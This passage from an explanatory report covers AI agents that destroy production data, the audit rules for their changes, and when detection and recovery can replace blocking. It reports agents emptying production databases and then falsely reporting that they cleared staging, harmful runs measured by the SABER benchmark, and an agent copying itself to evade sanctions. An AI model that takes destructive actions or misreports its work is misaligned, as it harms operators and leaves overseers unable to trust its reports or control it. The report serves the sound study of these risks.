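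The 26 misleading reports are about 4% of the reports that agents wrote. The true number is probably higher, because Kaya and colleagues reread only the reports that their program had flagged, and the program accepts any report that contains the name of the changed object. Most of the 26 concerned Valkey. Typically, an agent had emptied production and reported that it had cleared staging, and one report added that production "was not affected".

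An operator could reduce missing reports by giving the agent more turns or by making it report before its last turn. The wrong reports are harder to deal with, because the agent's mistake about which database it was using carries over into its report. A state comparison would still catch the damage.

The study's figures for permanent loss also leave out some real damage, because only one row in 50 was marked and a small deletion can easily miss every protected row. One task asked the agent to repair a nightly report that failed on five orders with negative totals, and in 19 of 612 trials the agent deleted production orders without touching a protected row.

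### How much weight the results can bear

Kaya and colleagues are unusually open about the study's problems, some of which are serious. Three of the seven hypotheses met their preregistered criteria, but two of those results, on least privilege and on backups, follow largely from how the researchers built the test.

The third was the hypothesis that attempted damage varies more between databases than between models. By the preregistered measure, it varied 4.1 times as much. But that measure also counted deletions and updates that the task had asked for, and it missed some destructive commands on Valkey and OpenSearch. When the researchers corrected for the missed commands and looked only at the hazardous tasks, the ratio fell to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 5.2. Actual data loss varied about as much between models as between databases. With default accounts, data was lost in 3.0%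 to 16.8% of trials across the four models and in 0% to 15.5% across the nine databases.

The number of trials also makes the results look more certain than they are. Each database has 36 versions of the tasks, and the researchers ran every version three times with each of the four main models. The repeats nearly always had the same outcome, so the 432 trials provide much less evidence than 432 independent trials would. On MySQL, 15.3% of trials with the default account ended in permanent loss. A calculation that treats the trials as independent puts the true rate between 12% and 19%, while one that allows for the repetition puts it between 7% and 25%. If the twelve core tasks are the unit of comparison, the benefit of restricted accounts is not statistically significant on any single database.

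The paper is a preprint by researchers who work on LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and the same team offers a commercial product. Their own connection for agents relies on the database's built-in read-only mode, so they stood to benefit if permissions clearly outperformed filters. They disclosed this in advance, and permissions did not clearly outperform filters. They also sent the draft to every vendor on 1 November 2026 and allowed 21 days for replies, none of which reported a factual error.

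A bigger concern is that nobody independent has checked the scoring. The researchers used an AI coding assistant to write and test the scoring program and dropped a planned human audit because they had not documented it well enough. They have released the records and the code, so others can repeat the analysis.

Finally, the experiment covers only commands sent to a database. It does not cover an agent deleting the whole server through a cloud provider, as happened at DataTalks.Club. It also excludes replicated databases and the managed services that many companies use.

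### Evidence from larger models

The models in the live trials were far smaller than those in commercial coding agents, so their loss rates may not apply to those agents. Within the study, model size made little difference to loss. In one set of runs with default accounts, permanent loss was 12.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% for one with 9 billion, and 12.7% for a newer one with 35 billion. The largest model's loss rate was no lower despite its much better performance on ordinary MongoDB and Valkey tasks.

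*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including two leading commercial ones, on 716 tasks in isolated software projects. Some projects contained malicious instructions, and others contained warnings that the requested action was unsafe. A third group had no attacker, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky one, for example between a targeted migration and a reset of the whole database.

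| Model | Harmful runs, all tasks | Harmful runs, no attacker | Harmful runs, warning present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 73.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 78.6% | 75.0% | 83.2% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model could not do the task or refused unnecessarily. They aren't comparable with the much lower rates of permanent loss on the databases, because Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard and also counted leaked data and unsafe file permissions as harm. A run could count as harmful even if the model only recommended an unsafe action. They also did not try to restore anything, so deleting a file with good backups would have scored as badly as deleting the only copy.

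The benchmark adds some evidence that using a larger model does not remove the problem. One of the two versions of Qwen3.5 in the table is more than forty times the size of the other, but their rates of harmful runs differ by about five percentage points. Even the best model did harm in more than half of its runs. Newer models may do better, and Hu and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5, which the agent in the Supabase deletion was using.

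There is less research on databases. In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that tests should let agents read from and write to a running database and include faults that spread from one part of the system to another. According to Kaya and colleagues, the benchmark scores frontier models on 106 PostgreSQL faults and deducts points for unsafe actions, but runs each fault only once. It also does not compare permissions with filters or test recovery. So no one has yet measured how much a good backup reduces the losses a frontier agent causes. The scripted mistakes give reason to expect a large reduction, because a restore works the same way whichever model issued the command.

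Hu and colleagues also recorded how often a model recognised a danger only after causing harm. This happened in 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs and 7.4% of GPT-5.4's, the highest rates among the models they tested. A late warning is useful to an operator who has a backup, because it shortens the time to detection. But even these two models gave no such warning in more than nine out of ten harmful runs, so a person or another system would have had to detect the damage.

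## What auditors accept as evidence

Many companies have to show an auditor that they control changes to their systems, including changes their agents make. The rules that apply to a company determine whether an auditor will accept detection and recovery in place of advance approval.

Most of these rules are older than language-model agents. In a January 2026 guest column for Compliance Week, Diana Mugambi wrote that for more than two decades assurance frameworks have assumed that people make the material decisions. NIST has started to adapt its own rules. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. But auditors examining an agent's changes still rely mainly on texts that describe people and ordinary programs.

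### Financial audits

Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's US standard for auditing financial controls, auditors choose which controls to test by how well they address the risk of a misstatement, regardless of whether the company labels them preventive or detective. The standard does not require someone to approve each change to a computer system, so a detective control can be enough by itself.

When one control is deficient, the auditor considers whether another compensates for it. The compensating control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. Suppose an agent can edit order totals that feed an online shop's accounts, and nobody approves its edits. The shop records sales of €1 million a month, and its auditor considers an error of €200,000 a year material. Each month an accountant compares recorded sales with payments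 received and investigates any difference above 5%. An error of €50,000 could pass this check every month and add up to €600,000 over the year, so the check does not compensate for the missing approval. With a limit of 1%, undetected errors could total at most €120,000 a year, and the auditor could accept the check.

This audit covers only financial reporting, so a shop with accurate accounts could pass it even if it could not restore its product catalogue.

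### Rules that ask for approval first

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls for US federal agencies that many companies also use. Under its change control, CM-3, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organisation reviews proposed changes, approves or rejects them with security and privacy in mind, and implements the approved ones. It also keeps records and monitors the work, but these steps do not replace approval.

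CM-3 has two limits that matter for agents. The organisation decides which types of change the control covers, so it could leave out routine edits to rows. STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* also lists CM-3 only for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, so NIST's baseline for low-impact systems does not include approval of each change. That baseline does include CM-5, which STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* lists for all three levels. Under CM-5, only qualified and authorised individuals may have the access needed to start a change. A stricter version adds automatic enforcement and audit records. According to the explanation reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, these records support "after-the-fact actions" if the organisation discovers an unauthorised change.

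Other controls in the catalogue require organisations to protect audit records from alteration and to make and protect backups. Meeting those requirements does not automatically exempt an organisation from CM-3, but NIST allows a compensating control in its place if the organisation documents why it gives comparable protection.

Companies that handle payment cards have less freedom because they follow PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). For every change to a production system component, it requires documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. Neither approval nor a recovery procedure can replace the other. A separate requirement allows only reviewed and approved changes to reach production.

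An agent that corrects a customer's address through an application is probably using the system rather than changing it, while one that alters a table's structure or deletes a server is clearly changing it. Some cases fall between these, such as a bulk `UPDATE` run directly on the database, and a company should agree with its assessor in advance on how to treat them.

SOC 2 leaves more to judgement. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, and customers often ask for one before signing a contract. The criterion for changes, CC8.1 in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), is a single sentence. It calls for the company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", among other steps. Because it includes data, the criterion covers many of the commands that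 agents send to a database.

The phrase "prior to implementation" appears only in the points of focus, which are characteristics listed below the criterion. A company can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point of focus, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023). The institute revised the points of focus in 2022, but *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the criteria did not change.

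A company could therefore argue that it meets CC8.1 by reviewing its agent's changes afterwards. That argument is weak if nobody approved the changes beforehand, since the criterion includes approval. The argument is much stronger if a manager approved a class of changes in advance, such as correcting the addresses on up to 20 orders per task, and a program then checks that each task stayed within that limit.

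Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled manner. More detailed rules under the act require the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and implement them.

The act also requires a firm that restores backup data with its own systems to use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source. The firm must test its restore procedures periodically, and after an incident it must check and reconcile the data. An agent's credential for the production server should therefore not work on the systems where engineers restore the data.

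| Rules | Approval before the change | Place of later review |
|---|---|---|
| *AS 2201* | Not required as such | Can be enough if it is precise and timely |
| SP 800-53 | Required for the types of change the organisation lists, on moderate-impact and high-impact systems | An addition, or a documented substitute |
| PCI DSS | Required for every change to a production component | A substitute only through a formal exception |
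| SOC 2 | Part of the criterion, though its timing is only a point of focus | Depends on the auditor's judgement |
| EU act | Required | Accepted for emergency changes |

### When a detective control can compensate

The PCI DSS rules on exceptions are the most detailed. A company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any extra risk. It must also go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires for the item under review.

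An assessor would probably not accept wanting an agent to work faster as a constraint that justifies relying on detection and recovery, because it is a preference. PCI DSS already requires companies to log everything that people with administrative access do, so a company can't count ordinary logging as an additional measure. It would need something more, such as an automatic state comparison after every task.

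The biggest difficulty is that the standard exists mainly to protect card data from theft, and a restore does not undo a disclosure.

The company has to explain its case on a worksheet. The example below is for a hypothetical company with two engineers and an agent that repairs the payment database at night.

| Worksheet field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Nobody is available to approve repairs from 23:00 to 07:00, and the shop cannot yet hire a third engineer |
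| Compensating controls | The agent can run only twelve repair scripts that an engineer has approved. A program compares the system before and after each run and reverses unexpected changes. An engineer reviews every run at 07:00 |
| Objective | The shop tracks and authorises all changes, and avoids unintended effects on security |
| Additional risk | A harmful change lasts until the program reverses it, and data exposed in that time stays exposed |
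| Validation | An engineer plants a fault in each script on a test copy and records whether the program reverses it |
| Maintenance | The engineer repeats this test after any change to the agent, the scripts or the database |

An assessor might accept this, largely because the agent cannot write its own commands at night. If the same worksheet listed only an alarm and a backup, it would not meet the requirement that someone authorise the change.

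The assessor reviews a compensating control every year, and the control cannot make up for a requirement the company missed in the past. If an agent ran unapproved changes for six months, a state comparison introduced today does not correct the missing approvals.

A company that could require approval but prefers another method has to use the customised approach. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS Compensating Controls vs. the Customized Approach* (2026) warns that organisations often confuse this with compensating controls. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* reserves the customised approach for organisations with strong risk management, which can design, test and maintain their own controls. The company has to supply a risk analysis and test results, and the assessor then devises further tests. Companies that assess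 themselves with a questionnaire cannot use this approach. The stated objective for changes still includes authorising them, so the company can choose how and when to approve them but can't drop approval altogether.

### Emergency changes

Most companies already accept emergency changes that nobody has fully reviewed beforehand. For example, if a payment system fails at 03:00, an engineer repairs it and completes the paperwork in the morning. The AICPA's points of focus include a process for authorising, testing and approving urgent changes, and the detailed EU rules provide for approval after implementation. The PCI DSS requirement on change procedures contains no such exception.

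The exception for emergency changes covers only some of an agent's repairs. Isambard's *Emergency Changes*, the procedure of a British supercomputing service, allows emergency changes only where the normal process would be too slow to prevent a major impact. A change that is urgent but not critical does not qualify. An auditor can check for abuse by counting how many changes were treated as emergencies. The exception is working as intended if 3 of 400 changes in a quarter were emergencies, but if 300 were, the company has in effect stopped requiring approval.

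A reviewer who examines an emergency change after the fact must be able to reject it, which means an engineer must be able to reverse it. A company that lets an agent make emergency changes should therefore exclude commands that cannot be undone. It should also record who declared the emergency, what the agent changed, and who reviewed the change and when.

### One agent in every role

Segregation of duties assumes that several people handle a change. WaTech's *Change Management Policy* (2024), which applies to Washington State agencies, distinguishes a requester, an implementer and an approver. If an agency has too few staff to separate the requester from the implementer, it may use documented compensating controls instead, but the approver must still be someone else.

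Under this rule, an agent could propose and run a change if extra controls were in place, but could not approve it. Migdal observes that a typical setup removes the separation entirely, because one agent can read a ticket and act on the database with every permission its tools have.

Adding a human approver does not always restore separation of duties. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change a table and then approves the command it proposes. The developer has approved their own request. To satisfy WaTech's rule, a colleague would have to approve it. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* similarly recommends that nobody approve or test their own work.

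Giving an agent one account for writing changes and another for approving them does not make the approval independent. When the agent uses both accounts in one task, the approval follows from the same reasoning as the change. The PCI Security Standards Council lets a small company have one person in two roles, with separate accounts and extra procedures that preserve accountability, but that person can answer for what they did under each account.

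None of the texts above defines independence for software, so it is less clear whether a second model counts as an independent reviewer. An auditor could reasonably treat the model as an automated control that a named employee is responsible for, and then ask how independent it is in practice. By analogy, the PCAOB's rules on when auditors may rely on other people's work require them to consider both the competence and the objectivity of those people, and a high degree of one does not make up for a low degree of the other.

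An auditor can judge a reviewer's competence from tests on commands known to be dangerous, like those Anthropic ran on its classifier. Objectivity is harder to show, and it requires that the agent cannot edit the reviewer's instructions, choose what evidence the reviewer receives, or repeat a request until the reviewer approves it. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but if both models receive the same false statement that a database is a staging copy, they will probably both approve its deletion.

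A second model that independently checks the target is a control that an auditor may accept for low-risk changes. The model is a poor substitute for a person where a rule requires approval by "authorized parties", because a company cannot hold a model accountable. A sensible compromise is for an employee to approve the types of change the model may pass, review a sample of its decisions, and personally approve any change the company could not reverse.

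### Design and operation

Auditors assess both the design and the operation of each control. For design, they ask whether the control would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. For operation, they ask whether it worked as designed and whether the people who performed it had the authority and skill to do so.

| Arrangement | Design | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, and an engineer reviews deletions every Monday | Deficient, since a volume deleted on Tuesday is gone before the review | Irrelevant, even if the engineer never missed a Monday |
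| The same hold, with a review every morning including weekends | Sound | Deficient if nobody did the reviews in August |
| The same hold and daily review, by an intern who cannot cancel a deletion | Sound if the design assigns the review to someone who can | Deficient, because the reviewer lacks the authority |

The period that evidence must cover depends on the purpose of the audit. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor gives an opinion on controls as of the end of the financial year and needs evidence that they worked for a sufficient time, which can be less than the whole year. To rely on a control when auditing the accounts, the auditor needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six or twelve months.

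The PCAOB states that an auditor has to test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors. A company therefore cannot show that its controls work by saying that its agents have never destroyed anything. The agents may have avoided doing damage only by chance, or they may have done damage that the company didn't notice.

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control from weakest to strongest as asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. To test a detective control, the auditor could have an engineer run a harmful `UPDATE` on a test copy of the database, then time how long the alarm takes to reach someone and how long that person takes to restore the data.

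Auditors don't need to retest fully automated controls as often. If an auditor has confirmed that the database rejects `DROP TABLE` from the agent's account, and that nobody has changed the grants since last year's test, the PCAOB's approach allows the auditor to rely on that test. This approach does not suit a language model that reviews commands as well, because the model can give different answers to similar inputs and its supplier may replace it during the year. One successful test therefore shows little about how the model will perform in the following months.

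### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors usually test a frequent control on a sample. Suppose a company's policy requires a review of every command its agent runs in production, and the agent runs 10,000 a month. The auditor selects 25 at random and finds a review record for each. Many of the other commands could still have gone unreviewed.

If a fraction *p* of all commands lack a review, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is:

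`(1 − p)^n`

To find the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For a sample of 25, *p* is 0.113. Up to 11.3% of the commands could lack a review, which is about 1,130 a month.

| Commands tested, all with a review | Highest plausible rate of missing reviews | Missing reviews per 10,000 commands |
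|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |

The true rate may well be zero, but a sample of 25 is too small to distinguish zero from 5% with much confidence. If the auditor finds one missing review in the sample, the highest plausible rate rises to 17.6%. The PCAOB does not require a control to work without any deviation, so an auditor may still accept the control after looking into the cause.

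An 11% gap can be tolerable for a person who makes 40 changes a month, because at most four or five would lack a review. An agent issues far more commands, so the same percentage leaves many more of them unreviewed. Most commands are harmless even without a review, but one destructive command is enough to lose a database, and a random sample of 25 from 10,000 commands has a 0.25% chance of including it.

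### Testing every command

An agent's work leaves electronic records, so an auditor doesn't have to sample. If the company stores commands in one table and reviews in another, a query can list every command that nobody reviewed in time:

```sql
SELECT c.id, c.task_id, c.run_at
FROM command_log c
LEFT JOIN reviews r
  ON r.command_id = c.id
 AND r.reviewer <> c.account
 AND r.reviewed_at BETWEEN c.run_at
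     AND c.run_at + interval '30 minutes'
WHERE r.command_id IS NULL;
```

The condition on `reviewer` excludes reviews that the agent recorded under its own account. The reviewer can be a program that runs a state comparison after each task. If the query returns no rows, every command in the log has a timely review, and there is no sampling uncertainty.

The result covers only commands in the log. If PostgreSQL's `log_statement` is set to `ddl`, for example, the query would miss a `DELETE` that removed every order. The auditor therefore has to establish that the log is complete before relying on it.

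To check that the log is complete, the auditor can have someone run a few known commands under the agent's account, including a `DELETE` and a function that changes rows, and then look for them in the log. The history of the logging settings shows whether anyone turned logging off during the year. PostgreSQL's own counters of changed rows give a total to compare with the log, if nobody has reset them. The auditor should also look for other accounts the agent could have used, because commands run through them would be logged under a different name or not logged at all.

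A complete log does not show that the reviews were done well. An employee can mark 200 alerts as read in a minute, and tired reviewers approve almost everything. After checking that every command has a recorded review, the auditor should repeat the reviews of the riskiest commands rather than a random sample.

### The evidence to keep

A company that relies on detection and recovery has to collect evidence while those controls operate, because it cannot recreate past reviews for an audit. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that if the documentation is incomplete, an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control is in place and working.

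| Evidence | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| List of agents | Each agent's accounts and permissions, the employee responsible for it, and the dates when its model or tools changed |
| Command log | Every command with its time, account and task, and the results of tests for completeness |
| Alert reviews | Who reviewed each alert, when, what they decided and what they did next |
| State comparisons | The data checked before and after, the change the task allowed, and any difference |
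| Restore tests | What engineers restored, from which backup, how long it took, how much data was missing, and who checked the result |
| Failures | Missed reviews, failed backups and late alarms, with their causes and repairs |
| Protection of logs and backups | The permissions on both, and the results of attempts to alter them with the agent's credentials |

Alert records need the times of both the event and the review. A record that an engineer "reviewed all alerts in March" doesn't show whether the review happened before a 48-hour hold ended. The records should also include failures, because an auditor who sees a year of daily checks with no missed review, late alarm or failed backup is more likely to suspect the records than to trust the control.

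Restore tests also matter for SOC 2, but how much depends on the report's scope. The AICPA's criteria for backups and recovery tests are in the availability category, which companies can choose to include. Its points of focus include monitoring for failed backups and periodically testing whether backup data is intact and complete. GitLab would have failed both, because its backup storage was empty. Customers who rely on a supplier to recover from an agent's mistake should check that the supplier's report covers availability.

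The company also has to keep the records long enough. A change management paper from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, recommends keeping authorisations for at least as long as the system is in operation, in case someone asks why or when a change happened. Using agents creates other records, such as the employee's instructions and the files the agent read, which companies often delete sooner. Without them, an investigator may know which command ran but not whether anyone asked for it.

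The hardest thing to prove is that the agent could not alter the logs or backups. A list of the agent's permissions may be incomplete, so a test is more convincing. A tester logs in with the agent's credentials, tries to delete a test backup and change an old log entry, and saves the server's refusals as evidence. The company should repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new permission or tool.

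## When detection and recovery can replace blocking

An auditor can accept detection and recovery in place of blocking at one company and reject the same arrangement at another, because the two companies are subject to different rules. Whether the arrangement is safe is a separate question, which security researchers debated for decades before agents existed.

### Recording a break-in instead of preventing it

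In the 1970s computer scientists discussed compromise recording, the idea that a weak lock may be enough if the owner is sure to learn of any break-in. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its plan can write a new one, which makes the stolen copy worthless. Computer systems seldom used the idea because an intruder can often repair the damage and edit the record of it, whereas forcing open a filing cabinet leaves dents.

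Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, applied a similar idea to employees. Suppose an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds the printer misconfigured, and cannot reach the administrator. An ordinary system would stop them from editing the configuration file, but an "optimistic" system lets them edit it, records the change, and leaves the administrator to decide later whether to keep it. Povey would still block actions that an administrator has classed as dangerous, and would extend this optimistic treatment only to questionable actions, which need unusual privileges but may be reasonable.

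Povey's Unix prototype, tudo, saves a copy of a file before the user changes it. His rules allow an operation only if someone has certified beforehand that another operation can return the data to a valid state. They also require a log that users can add to but not edit. The scheme assumes that users generally behave well, that they rarely need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. Peisert and Bishop (2010) share Povey's motive in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, where they warn that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

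In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson argues that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers matter more than prevention. His analogy is home security. Most houses are easy to break into, yet few owners pay for the defences of a bank vault. Burglars weigh what they could steal against the chance and severity of punishment, and locks discourage only the casual ones. He makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker, so avoiding mistakes matters more.

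### What survives when the actor is an agent

Detection and recovery work the same way whether a person or an agent issued the command, but according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), fines or prison may not deter agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses sanctions better suited to software, such as disabling an agent, confiscating its assets or modifying it, but notes that they are difficult to design. For example, an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, according to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025).

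A company's database agent is an easier case because an administrator controls its credentials. Revoking them stops the agent's next command whether or not losing access matters to it, but does not deter the first harmful command.

Companies can still hold people responsible. Obsidian Security's *When an AI Agent Deletes Your Database* (2026) places practical responsibility on whoever gave the agent its access. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that human accountability will not be enough in an economy with billions of AI actors, and that the law will also have to create incentives for the agents themselves.

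A company with an agent is therefore closer to Lampson's national security case than to his homeowner. Two of Povey's assumptions are also weaker for agents. An employee who oversteps can learn from a conversation with the administrator, but an agent may begin its next task without that lesson unless someone changes its instructions. Questionable actions may not be rare either, because an agent can attempt more in a day than an employee does in a year. The assumption that engineers can still make true is that an administrator can repair the damage, so detection and recovery must rely on it more for agents than they did for people.

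### Six conditions

A company can reasonably let an agent run a type of command without blocking it if all of these conditions hold:

1. Engineers can reverse the effect.
2. Someone will find the harm before the copies or the hold expire.
3. A limit bounds the damage the agent can do before the alarm.
4. The agent cannot reach the logs or the backups.
5. Nothing leaves the system.
6. The company can tolerate the recovery time.

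*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts a change as reversible only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have permission to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS did not meet the second condition, because Railway recovered the data and PocketOS could not have done so itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive.

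Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call, on a scale from R0 (tools that only read) to R4 (effects such as disclosure). Of the 203 tools above R0, they rated 115 as R4 and only 31 as exactly restorable. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the differences concerned who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, which depend on the company as much as on the tool.

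Reversibility can also depend on how the agent uses a tool, although *Revisable by Design* treats the reversible share of a task as determined by its tools before the task starts. ClickHouse, for example, can restore a table for eight minutes after it is dropped, unless the agent adds `SYNC` to the command. A company therefore has to assess the exact form of a command. It also has to test the undo. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git did not fully restore the earlier state if the user was in the middle of merging two versions.

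For each kind of damage, a company has to check whether someone will find the harm before the backups expire. Some mistakes will go unnoticed however long the company keeps its backups, because no alarm, comparison or customer complaint would reveal them.

Even prompt detection is too slow if the agent can destroy more in the meantime than the company can restore. Atlassian confirmed its mistake within 40 minutes of the first deletion, but the script had already removed 883 customer sites. With a cap of 20 sites an hour, the script would have deleted at most 20 by then, and Atlassian could have restored those much sooner. The cap has to count affected sites or rows rather than commands, since a single command can delete them all. Such a cap is a preventive control, so detection never replaces blocking entirely. But it interrupts only unusually large jobs and doesn't require anyone to judge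 individual commands.

The logs and backups must be out of the agent's reach because every other condition depends on them. Povey considered a subtler risk than deletion, that a user could fill the disk so the system can no longer record anything. If tudo's storage runs low, it therefore aborts the session and rolls back the user's actions. An agent could fill a disk by accident, for example by copying a large database. Agents should likewise lose their write access when logging or backups fail, even though this interrupts their work.

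Detection and recovery can replace blocking only if nothing leaves the system, because, as Lampson acknowledges, recovery does not help with secrecy. Povey describes a less obvious version of the problem. If a user loosens the permissions on a password file, an administrator can tighten them again but can never be sure what the user did in between. Sent messages and payments also fail this condition. Detecting a leak still has some value if the company can replace what leaked, as an army can replace a leaked plan.

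Finally, a company may be able to restore all its data but unable to wait for the restore to finish. Povey suggests that optimistic access suits health care, where refusing someone access can do more harm than a bad edit, and that strict access suits accounting, where fraud is the greater risk. But a hospital that can tolerate one wrong entry for an hour may not be able to go an hour without its list of drug allergies. It could let an agent edit records but forbid it to drop the table.

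### What a check is worth

Even if a company meets all six conditions, blocking may be cheaper. Lampson describes practical security as a balance between the cost of protection and the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. A version for agents needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a command is harmful.
- *r* is the chance that someone finds and repairs the harm in time.
- *C* is the cost of an incident that the company repairs.
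- *L* is the cost of one that it does not repair.
- *m* is the share of harmful commands that a check misses.
- *a* is the cost of checking one command, including delays and wrongly blocked work.

Without a check, the expected loss per command is *p*[*rC* + (1 − *r*)*L*]. With one, the company pays *a* for every command and still suffers the share *m* of that loss. Checking therefore pays when:

`a < (1 − m) · p · [rC + (1 − r)L]`

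Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, a repaired incident costs $5,000, an unrepaired one costs $2,000,000, and the check misses 20% of harmful commands. These values are illustrative.

| Chance of repair in time (*r*) | Most that a check is worth per command |
|---|---|
| 0 | $160 |
| 0.9 | $16 |
| 0.99 | $2 |
| 1 | $0.40 |

If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a two-minute review costs about $3.30, which is worth paying at *r* = 0.9 but not at 0.99. An automatic check that costs a cent is worth having even when every repair succeeds. Good recovery can therefore justify dropping human review, but it hardly ever justifies dropping permissions or filters, which cost almost nothing per command unless they block useful work.

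The quality of the review matters as much as its price. The testers in Anthropic's study let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. At that miss rate, a review is worth at most $2.80 when *r* = 0.9, so a two-minute review costs more than it is worth.

*Usable Security* (Lampson, 2009) observes that the factors in calculations like this one are usually unknown and that people seldom try to estimate them. Even if an agent has run 10,000 commands without harm, its true rate of harmful commands could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would triple every figure in the table.

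Estimating *r* is harder still. If engineers find and repair a deliberately planted harmful change in twelve monthly drills in a row, *r* could still be as low as 0.78, and a check could be worth $35. Showing at the same confidence that *r* is at least 0.99 takes 299 successful drills in a row. Daily restore tests reach that number within a year, but they don't test whether anyone notices the damage, so a company that claims a 99% chance of repair is probably guessing.

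### What the formula leaves out

The formula averages losses over many commands, which is misleading for a company that cannot survive the worst loss. At 10,000 commands a month and *r* = 0.99, the chance of at least one unrepaired loss in a year is about 11%. A company with $1 million in reserve would not survive a $2 million loss. The check would cut the chance of such a loss to just over 2%, so the company could sensibly pay more than $2 for the check, though a large firm with the same systems might not.

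The formula also treats each harmful command as a separate accident. An agent that has mistaken production for staging may issue a hundred wrong commands before an alarm stops it, so *C* and *L* should describe the damage from the whole burst. A check is more valuable when catching the first command may prevent the rest, but it will probably miss all of them if it relies on the agent's mistaken belief. Estimating the chance and amount of harm per task is therefore safer for agents.

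The most serious omission is that one credential can defeat both layers. Suppose in a tenth of harmful cases the agent has found a credential that can delete the backups and bypass the check. Then *r* falls from 0.99 to about 0.89, and the expected loss per command rises from about $2.50 to $22. Yet the check is worth only $1.80, because the credential bypasses it in the cases that cause most of the loss. The company should spend its money on moving the backups to an account that this credential cannot reach.

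### Six commands

The following defaults assume a production system, tested backups, and logs and backups that the agent cannot reach.

| Command | What reverses it | Condition most likely to fail | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE` of one order's address | The old value, from an audit table or a side copy | Someone notices before the parcel leaves | Let it run and compare the rows afterwards |
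| `DROP TABLE` | A backup and the change log | The company can tolerate the outage | Block |
| Deleting a volume | Cancelling within the hold window | Someone notices before the hold ends | Let it run only if the hold outlasts the longest likely absence and the service can stand the outage |
| Deleting an encryption key | Cancelling within the waiting period | Someone notices before the period ends | Let the agent disable the key if the outage is tolerable, and have a person delete it |
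| Opening a database to the internet | Restoring the old network rule | Nothing leaves the system | Block |
| Paying a supplier | Nothing, unless the supplier returns the money | Nothing leaves the system | Require approval above a set amount, and cap the daily total |

`DROP TABLE` could meet all six conditions in a company that can restore the table in minutes. Blocking it is still the better default in production because agents seldom have a good reason to drop a table there, so the block rarely interferes with legitimate work. Agents should be allowed to drop tables on a staging copy, where they do so often and little depends on the data.

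For a volume, the default depends on the provider. The provider's hold must cover the volume's backups and every way the agent could delete the volume.

An agent can disable an encryption key instead of deleting it, which is safer. Dependent applications will fail much as they would after deletion, but nobody has to reverse the change before a deadline. A person can delete the key months later, after checking that no backup still needs it. If disabling the key would stop a service that customers rely on, that step needs approval too.

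Ease of reversal is a poor guide to whether detection and recovery can replace blocking. If an agent changes a network rule and opens access to a database, an engineer can restore the old rule in seconds, but by then a stranger may have copied the data. A change that only closes access is safer because the worst result is usually an outage. It can also lock out the engineer who has to reverse it, so that engineer needs another way in.

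Some irreversible actions are too small to be worth checking. If an agent sends $20 refunds that nobody can recover, a check that catches 80% of mistakes saves an average of only 16 cents per refund, even if 1% of refunds are wrong. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity. The daily cap is still necessary, because 10,000 wrong refunds would cost $200,000.

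### Three positions

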